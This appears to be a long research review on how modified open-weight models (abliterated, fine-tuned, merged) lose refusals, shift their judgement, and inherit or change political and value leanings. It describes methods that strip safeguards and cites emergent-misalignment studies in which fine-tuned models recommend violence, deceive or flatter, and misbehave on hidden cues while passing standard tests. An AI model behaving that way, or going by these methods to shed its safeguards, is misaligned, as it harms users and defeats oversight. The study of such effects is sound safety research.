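Abliteration seems to do little damage to a model's knowledge. Anthropic found no drop on science questions after modifying GLM-5.3. An abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, scores 83.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 84.4% for the original. The copy does worse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions for which a popular answer is false. It picks the common misconception more often, and its score on one version of the test falls from 40.3% to 34.5%. This is only one pair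 of models, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model would still complete a long piece of work.

### Side effects on decisions

Fafuła's share-price experiment, described earlier, is a more careful test of what else abliteration changes. No model refused the task, so any difference between an edited model and its original is a side effect of abliteration, not a view that refusals had hidden.

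Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which several AI models discuss shares on the Warsaw exchange. For each share and week, he saved the briefs from four "analysts" and the transcript of a debate, then gave them to the models under test, which played the fund's research director. Each model made five predictions per share per week, a total of 5,400. The instructions, evidence and software were the same throughout, and the same modifier had made both abliterated models.

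The edited Gemma model predicted a rise more often than the original by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen model did so by 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). In each family the edited version was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks, and the difference also appeared when the market fell. This is the most reliable of Fafuła's results because he registered the hypothesis before collecting the data.

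The models also stated how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Abliteration raised Qwen's average by 0.109 and lowered Gemma's by only 0.008, but the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen also looked beyond the coming week more often after the edit, choosing a one-week horizon about 55% of the time, down from about 95%. The same modifier had edited both models, yet a user who knew how abliteration had changed one of them could not have predicted the change in the other.

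General damage to the models is an unlikely cause. The edited Qwen followed the required format as well as the original did, and every answer from all four models was usable. Abliteration changed which way the models leaned, though none of them had real skill at picking shares.

Some of the smaller findings are weaker. Fafuła had also predicted that very low confidence would become rarer after abliteration, but hardly any such answers appeared in either version. He picked the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data. He also found that the edited models used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own predictions, but he had not fixed the list of words in advance, even though his plan required it.

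The test is very narrow, covering one modifier's work on one job in one language, Polish, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. Fafuła points out that the optimism may reflect a general increase in positivity or agreeableness rather than anything specific to finance. That would matter far more, because a more agreeable assistant would affect every user who asks it for advice. A test with decisions unrelated to money would help separate these explanations.

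Google and Alibaba didn't train these changes into the original models, users didn't request them, and the modifier was trying to remove refusals. So on this task, at least, part of the models' decisions reflects no one's values.

### More say for the user, but few new opinions

When a modifier removes a model's refusals, the developer no longer decides whether users get what they ask for. That decision passes to whoever writes the instructions, who may be the user or the builder of an application. The 80.0% in Sokhansanj's test measures this shift.

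It doesn't measure the models' opinions. Suppose a user asks Heron-Free, the uncensored model from the earlier example, to write speeches for and against Taiwanese independence. The model will write both, and neither reveals a stance. If the user then asks which speech is right, the model has to draw on what it learned in training, and most of that came from Heron's original developer. Ko's abliterated Qwen behaved similarly when asked about Taiwan.

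One of Sokhansanj's results may point in the same direction. Compliance increased least for requests that involved prejudice. He suggests that makers of uncensored models care less about enabling prejudice than about removing other limits. But the small increase could also partly reflect a stance that remained after the refusals were removed. Some of these requests are for an explanation of a supposed defect of a racial group or of women. A model that no longer refuses can still reply that the claim is false, and a judge would probably mark that as non-compliance. Sokhansanj has published the models' answers, so anyone could check how often they rejected the claim.

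Abliteration moved some of Qwen's political scores in Ko's study, and Fafuła's results show that it can also change decisions, but both effects were much smaller than the change in refusals. The evidence so far supports treating an abliterated model as the original developer's model with the refusals mostly gone and some unpredictable shifts in its judgement.

That description may not fit uncensored models made by fine-tuning, because a model can learn opinions from the training conversations as well as willingness to answer. A fine-tune that complied with every one of Sokhansanj's requests would get the same compliance score whether it had kept the original model's politics or acquired those of the person who fine-tuned it.

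## Ordinary fine-tunes and merges: changes nobody intended

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to handle a language or subject better, or to write in a certain style. They don't object to its refusals, and their training data usually has nothing to do with refusals. Fine-tuning can still weaken them, and it sometimes changes the model's other behavior too.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

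Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They used public collections of everyday instructions and answers to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

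Fine-tuning for one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the share of answers with the worst score from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. A second dataset, Dolly, had a somewhat smaller effect. The models lost more of their caution about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than about other subjects.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. New training may overwrite the weights that produced the refusals, because nothing in the new data requires the model to refuse. Alternatively, a dataset in which the assistant always does what it is told may teach the model to comply in general.

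### One dataset in nine languages

Both models are long out of date, but small current ones show the same weakness, and the language of the training data matters a great deal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 English training examples with the help of Google's Gemini and checked that none concerned safety. They translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language separately, with three runs per combination. Counting variations in the training settings, they evaluated 357 models.

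The test was a set of 440 unsafe requests, which native speakers had checked in every language. These are some of the compliance rates when the requests were in English:

| Model | Before training | After training in English | In Portuguese | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

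The fall in the Qwen row probably isn't an improvement, because that model also became less willing to answer ordinary requests. The training may have damaged it. Gemma's compliance with ordinary requests hardly changed.

Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters shifted less in English. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before, but training in a foreign language generally made it slightly more cautious on English requests. A developer who built a Portuguese assistant from it and ran only the standard English safety test would have missed this increase in unsafe responses.

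The training in these experiments was fairly aggressive. With gentler settings, Gemma-3-1B's compliance on English requests rose to between 36.8% and 44.8%, a much smaller increase than in the table. The Portuguese version's compliance on Portuguese requests still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. In a smaller check on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama again complied more after training and Qwen less.

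Hawkins and colleagues also measured how differently each model internally represents harmful and harmless requests, and how far training moved that difference. In five of the six models, English training moved it furthest, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate. Small movements made the Llama models more compliant and made the larger Gemma and Qwen models refuse more. The size of the internal change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals. Changes in general ability are also a poor guide, because ability rose in some models that became less safe and fell in others.

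### Fine-tunes that people had already published

Researchers made the models in those experiments. An earlier study, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), also tested 12 fine-tunes that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. The team gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used an automatic classifier to count replies that attacked people for characteristics such as race or religion.

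An uncensored Llama 2 variant produced toxic text in 10.0% of cases, compared with 6.3% for its parent. An abliterated Gemma 2 variant did so in 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for its parent. A fine-tune of Microsoft's Phi-3 whose name gives no hint of uncensoring also reached 10.0%, compared with 3.5% for its parent. A user judging by the names would have expected a larger increase from the Gemma variant and a smaller one from the Phi-3 fine-tune.

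Part of the reason is that toxicity and refusal are different things. Most of the prompts are text fragments for the model to continue, so a model can avoid writing abuse without refusing, and suppressing refusal needn't make it abusive.

The study also trained six official chat models on Dolly, which allows a rough test of the two explanations Qi and colleagues proposed. The developers of four of these models had also published the pretrained versions.

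| Model | Toxic replies, pretrained | Official chat version | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

If the models were only forgetting their safety training, each should drift back towards its pretrained rate. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did, but the older Gemma went well past its pretrained rate and Llama 2 hardly moved. If the models were learning a style from the new data, those trained on the same data should end up with similar rates. All six, including two Phi models, started between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%. These results fit learning slightly better than forgetting, but six small models are not enough to settle the question.

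### What a merge inherits

Merging models adds no training data, but the merged model can still lose a parent's safeguards, because averaging weakens anything that only one parent learned.

Suppose five people each fine-tune the same base model, and only one of them trains it to refuse harmful requests. Someone then averages the five results:

merged weights = base weights + (change 1 + change 2 + change 3 + change 4 + change 5) ÷ 5

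The merge includes the change that produces refusals at a fifth of its strength, combined with four unrelated changes. Refusals that the base model already had and all five fine-tunes kept are much more likely to survive, since every parent model contributes them.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, several languages and safety, then merged the five. At 4 billion parameters, simply averaging their weights produced a model that refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests. A method that discards each model's smallest changes and resolves conflicts between the rest reached 68.5%. A third method, which adds a model only if it raises the merged model's scores on useful skills, refused about as few as simple averaging, perhaps because it sometimes left out the safety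 model.

But a merged model doesn't always inherit the weaker safeguards. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tunes of a small Gemma model. One learned to grade how harmful medical requests are and refused 0.8% of attempts to trick it into helping. The other learned to refuse such attempts and refused 88.0% of them. Each of four merging methods kept refusal between 81% and 85%, but grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to 12.9% or less.

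The likely reason is that refusal training, which used about 262,000 examples, had changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training, which used 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the plain average refused 58.8% of attacks and one of the other methods only 29.2%. So in an equal merge, the more heavily trained parent influences the result more, whatever the person merging them intended.

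Blending a chat model with its own pretrained version has a more predictable result. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) does this with a Gemma model and a Qwen model to make their stated confidence more accurate. It reports that scores on a test of toxic language worsened as the pretrained share grew, until they levelled off near those of the pretrained model. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. That is a fair answer to concerns about determined attackers, but it offers little reassurance to someone who downloads the merge expecting it to behave like the chat model.

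### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, models mostly became more willing to do what users asked. But in 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

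How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found them 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better estimate of ordinary behaviour.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because subtle errors are the ones someone assembling a dataset would miss. But these datasets were full of deliberate errors, and an ordinary dataset with a few mistakes is a much milder case.

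#### Open models differ widely

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one that began with a person who has been betrayed. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about tracking the betrayer down with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs. Three other models did so in one of the two runs.

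Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used a wider range of training data and found the effect in much smaller models. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up:

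shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved on 20% of prompts before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 across all the datasets, and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.306. Four Gemma and Qwen models scored around 0.2, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the shift.

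Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. These findings may not conflict, because the consistent cases in the first study were all above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the second has 70 billion. The choice of training data probably explains much of the remaining difference. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, asked them Betley's eight questions, and found a misalignment rate of 0.00 across them, which agrees with the weak results that Schreiber and Goldstein got from smaller models. Other datasets had far stronger effects.

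The ranking of individual models is less certain, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and in the other study Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect in only one of two runs.

#### Why narrow training might spread

The best-known explanation is that fine-tuning can change the model's default persona. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default. If every fine-tuning example contains harmful advice, the easiest adjustment may be to write more like a malicious character on every subject.

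This explains why wrong advice about cars and wrong advice about health have similar effects. It also fits *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model's internal activity as it reads a question before the narrow training predicts how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. The tendency therefore seems to be partly present before that training.

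If different fine-tunes bring out the same bad persona, though, they should misbehave in much the same way. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on Betley's questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. The fine-tunes may bring out several personas, but that explanation is hard to test if it can add a new persona for each result.

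Betley and colleagues suggested that the model picks up on the intent behind its examples. If so, training on insecure code that a user requested for a lesson should not cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an open-weight study by Dickson in which this training still raised misalignment significantly. But overall misalignment in Dickson's study was well under 1%, so the study is weak evidence either way.

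Schreiber and Goldstein blame overtraining. They saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Knowing when the change happens is useful for preventing it, but doesn't explain why extra training should make a model malicious rather than merely worse.

Some of the apparent misalignment may also be due to damage from the training. Ministral, the worst model in the comparison, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and its answers became incoherent much more often. Damage cannot explain all of it, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and shifted far less. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B scored almost perfectly, but because of its unusual design, the training method reached only some of the relevant weights. Its score may therefore be weak evidence about its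 character.

The persona account best explains why a change in one subject spreads to others. Nobody could have used any of these explanations to predict which model would go wrong.

### Changes without an author

Suppose someone trains Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, on a thousand harmless Portuguese conversations, and it starts to answer requests it used to refuse. The company that made Heron wanted the refusals. The person who retrained it wanted better Portuguese and may never have tried an unsafe request. Her users only asked for a Portuguese assistant. The new behaviour doesn't reflect anyone's values, because nobody chose it.

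She still seems responsible, since the risk has been public knowledge since 2023 and she could have tested for it. But being responsible for a change is different from choosing it. Skipping a test does not determine which refusals disappear or whether the model becomes more or less compliant, and the same data pushed Gemma and Qwen in opposite directions.

The people who chose the pretraining text are also hard to blame, even if the malicious personas come from that text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study by Tice and colleagues that compared models trained on four selections of pretraining data. All of the models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that started out least misaligned.

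### How far simple precautions help

Better training habits might prevent much of this, but the obvious precaution, mixing examples of refusals into the new data, only partly worked when Qi and colleagues tested it. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of worst-scoring answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate to 21.8%, and 500 reduced it to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The best of these results undid a little under half of the damage.

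Merging can also undo some of the damage from fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety while keeping the new skill, without using any safety data. *BYOL* (2026) describes versions of Gemma-3 for Chichewa and Māori. These versions nearly matched Google's original on bias and toxicity when merged with it, and did worse when unmerged. But those tests were in English, and Hawkins and colleagues' results in Portuguese are a reason to repeat them in Chichewa and Māori.

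Stopping training early works well against emergent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping when the model had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, they would have had to stop at 75% and 87%. Knowing when to stop requires testing for misalignment during training, and the tests can miss it. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cue.

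These precautions take little effort, but they only help if the people who publish fine-tunes use them. The 12 community models in the 2024 toxicity study were downloaded more than 60,000 times in total in one month. Hawkins and colleagues found no safety test results in the documentation for any of them.

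## Experiments on which values survive from the base model

Anyone who makes a derivative starts from a model that already leans one way or another on many questions. A pretrained model reflects its training text, and the official chat version also reflects the developer's later choices. Researchers have tested models at successive points in training to see how much of each influence lasts.

### Stances during instruction tuning

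Bhatia and colleagues further trained four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The questions came from a collection written by people in 75 countries. Each copy answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

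The instruction-tuning experiments compared two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks with answers. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration was 0.38 higher, and most of that change came within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer was only 0.01 higher, but its probability of a supportive answer was 0.15 higher.

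The datasets' stances explain much of the difference. Of the examples on the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody assembled either dataset to teach a model about immigration. Someone fine-tuning a model who chooses between them for general usefulness is also choosing a set of stances, probably without knowing it.

Safety behaviour may follow a similar pattern. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of Google's closed model, Gemini, come from pretraining and instruction tuning together, not from later reinforcement learning. The team warned against assuming the same of other models.

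### When preference data changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then put their instruction-tuned models through preference optimisation with two widely used datasets. They tried three algorithms: PPO, which belongs to the older method with a separate scoring model; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that makes no comparison with the starting model. They conclude that this stage changed stances very little. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback:

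| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

DPO changed support "very little," but that phrase is too strong for SimPO, which raised support on immigration by more than instruction tuning on Alpaca had. The model also became less neutral in all nine cases. The conclusion holds better for the large shifts from WildChat than for the small ones from Alpaca.

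The changes are probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position. They differ in length, tone or style, so a model that learns to favour the preferred answer learns almost nothing about which side to take.

To test this explanation, the researchers made a dataset of paired answers that differed widely in values. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other.

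With this data, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it towards opposition but did not make that its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed it by at most 0.02 because the algorithm penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. The same preferences can therefore change a model's stance substantially or hardly at all, depending on the algorithm and the model's initial stance.

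### Reward models that prefer "freedom" or "love"

Developers build the older method's scoring model, called a reward model, from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the reward model inherits that language model's preferences.

Researchers examined ten leading open-weight reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

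To test whether this was more than an anecdote, the researchers used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect preference and not just word frequency. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

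The preference is relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The same difference appeared in the underlying language models. Both the pretrained and official chat versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 showed it in the probabilities they gave to 82 of the nouns. Christian and colleagues also compared every Llama 3 chat model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 chat model from 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

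#### Training on identical data

Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed.

The researchers also trained pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a second source, and the gap narrowed substantially with more data, at around 100,000 preferences. Changing the source of the preferences made little difference. But reward models built on Qwen, which favour communion words even more than Gemma's do, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, although that team used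 a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

A model fine-tuned with a reward model from this group inherits values from two base models, its own and the one the reward model was built from.

### Why a strong default is hard to reverse

Christian and colleagues give the formula that this kind of training approximates. For each possible answer,

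tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(beta × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": after the multiplication, all the probabilities are rescaled so that they add up to 1. Beta sets how much the reward counts against the base model's habits. (Bhatia and colleagues use the same letter for the penalty on leaving the starting model, so there a large beta means less change.)

Suppose beta is 1, the base model is six times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model scores "love" higher by 1. Multiplying the odds by exp(−1), about 0.37, makes "love" a much more common answer, but "freedom" is still about 2.2 times as likely. Only a reward advantage above about 1.8, the natural logarithm of 6, would make "love" the more likely answer.

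The example also shows how a base model can influence the result twice, through the starting odds and through the reward model's score. If human judges' preference for "love" justified an advantage of 2, "love" would end up ahead by about 1.2 to 1. But if the reward model comes from the same family, which also favors "freedom", and gives "love" an advantage of only 1, "freedom" stays ahead.

The size of beta, which sets the strength of the penalty, matters just as much. At a beta of 0.1, "love" would need a reward advantage of about 18 to overtake. This is why PPO with a strong penalty barely changed the Llama model's stance on immigration, even with data that took a clear side.

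Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, just raises the probability of the example answers, with no reward to outweigh and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. That probably explains why it changes stances so easily in these experiments, and why it moved partisan models back to the political center in the study by Liu and colleagues described earlier, when DPO did not.

### Pretraining or the developer's later training

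Some evidence suggests that pretraining, which Bhatia and colleagues did not study, affects models' political positions less than the later stages of training do. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the pretrained and chat versions of seven open-weight models. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. They also chose which had acted less justifiably, so that Bladon and Bent could discard scenarios where a model merely favored one of the names.

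The pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even-handed about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training shifted the model's view of China in the direction its developer's home country would suggest. With so few families, this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The paper's title also overstates the finding, because post-training uses data too, and the study did not examine who chose that data.

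If the result is right, a modifier can avoid most of that lean by starting from the pretrained Qwen 2.5 instead of having to train it out of the chat version. However, pretrained models are poor at multiple-choice questions, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that these models may have preferences the test cannot detect.

Studies of domestic politics suggest that the political lean measured in a pretrained model may depend on the test format. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave political quizzes to five pretrained models. Their scores were close to those of random answers, and 42% of responses were invalid. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) instead asked for policy recommendations in open-ended text, and the pretrained models leaned left, though more mildly than the chat models.

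Preferences that no developer would think to train probably depend more on pretraining. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. They counted a model as biased on a question if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and called a bias "deep" if it survived and "shallow" if it did not. Because Olmo 3 is openly documented, they could follow both kinds of bias through its training stages.

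| Stage of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Almost all of the increase after pretraining was in shallow biases. The deepest biases of the instruction-tuned model matched the pretrained model's favourite answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the shallowest. Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases were harder to remove, with further fine-tuning cutting them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But there were more than twice as many shallow biases to begin with, so both kinds may have fallen by about the same proportion.

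Two other studies also find lasting traces of the base model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a psychological model of politeness to open models during reinforcement learning. Values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model had a more persistent effect than the feedback data or the training method. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models. The models already separated moral concepts such as care, loyalty and authority after pretraining, and later training changed the arrangement selectively. This shows where the concepts come from but not which values the models favor, because a model can tell loyalty from fairness without preferring either.

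### Changing a model's politics on purpose

Despite this inheritance, fine-tuning can give models new political leanings. Rozado fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT learned from about 34,000 passages, including articles from left-leaning magazines, excerpts from left-leaning authors and machine-written answers. RightWingGPT learned from about 32,000 right-leaning passages, and DepolarizingGPT from about 14,000 meant to reconcile the two sides. On political quizzes, LeftWingGPT moved left and RightWingGPT moved right, as intended, while DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the centre.

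A score on the Political Compass Test would be weak evidence by itself, because fine-tuning often shifts a model's score whatever the training data is about, according to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025). But an effect unrelated to the content of the training data would not move the left-wing and right-wing models to opposite sides, each to the side its maker chose. Both models also wrote mostly what their makers intended in the open-ended test of policy recommendations.

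Fine-tuning can also change the political leanings of open-weight models. *PoliTune* (2024) moved Mistral-7B to the right using preference pairs in which the rejected answer argued the Democratic Party's line. This was an early use of the wide gap between preferred and rejected answers that Bhatia and colleagues later tested. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using a single graphics processor to change the political stance of four models that had leaned left.

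The newest experiments use far less data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that favoured either free markets or intervention. All the answers were dry, factually defensible and free of offensive content. The models shifted right or left accordingly on economics, and also on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

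Some of the datasets resembled ordinary commercial ones. Fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model left about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics answers did. A company training an HR assistant could therefore change its model's politics by accident.

The effect is smaller on some measures. On questions from American opinion surveys, the model's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. On Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09, compared with −0.19 and +0.17 for GPT-4.1. The two models went through different training procedures, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models are harder to shift. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most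 of the rightward one.

### Defaults that nobody contests

A preference for "freedom" can outlast training on 77,000 preference pairs, while 200 economics answers can change a model's politics, because the amount of data matters less than whether it favors one side. General preference data mostly rewards clear and helpful answers, and presumably very few of the pairs set freedom against love. Rozado's passages and Graham's economics answers were consistently one-sided.

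Christian and colleagues' own work supports this reading. To check one of their measures, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the measure detected the change. Training can therefore shift word preferences when it targets them, and they persist through ordinary training because it targets something else.

Defaults therefore tend to persist except where a modifier targets them. If a modifier gives the imaginary Heron conservative views on taxation, Heron-Free will probably express them. On questions she never considered, such as whether a user should put a career before a marriage, the model's answers will mostly reflect the values it got from its developer and its pretraining text. For the same reason, a regional model can learn a local language without adopting local opinions, and a model can keep a state's official positions after someone removes its refusals,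 as Ko's abliterated Qwen did with some of them.

Fine-tuning can change a value less than intended, as when DPO moved the Llama model only partway towards opposing immigration. It can also change the model's values on topics outside the modifier's dataset, so she cannot assume that those have stayed the same. A default that survives fine-tuning isn't necessarily one that the original developer chose. Nothing in these studies suggests, for example, that anyone at Meta decided that Llama should prefer freedom to love.

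### Do these tests measure values?

Many of these findings rest on single words or forced choices, and researchers disagree about what such answers reveal.

The reward-model study has a good internal check, since the preference for agency or communion words reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. But a second set of words, sorted by moral theme, partly failed this check. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did under both prompts, which looks more like a tendency to mention authority than approval of it. The experiments also measure only the reward models' scores, not whether a chat model trained with a Llama-based reward model gives different advice about careers or marriages.

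A further difficulty is that a model's preferences can change when the question is reworded. Across the four models that Vo and colleagues compared, only about a quarter of strong preferences persisted when the scenario changed. Olmo gave 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 13% of the time when the request came up in ordinary situations such as a raffle. Christian and colleagues got consistent results across 54 prompt variations, but these were all versions of the same direct question.

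The values a model appears to hold can also depend on how it is questioned. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 5,144 situations and had them rate possible responses one at a time, choose between pairs of responses, and write their own. The researchers then ranked ten broad values by how strongly each kind of answer expressed them. In the typical model, the ranking from ratings correlated 0.73 with the ranking from choices but only 0.43 with the ranking from free answers. The free-answer figure also depends on the software used to identify values in the text, and five such programs often disagreed.

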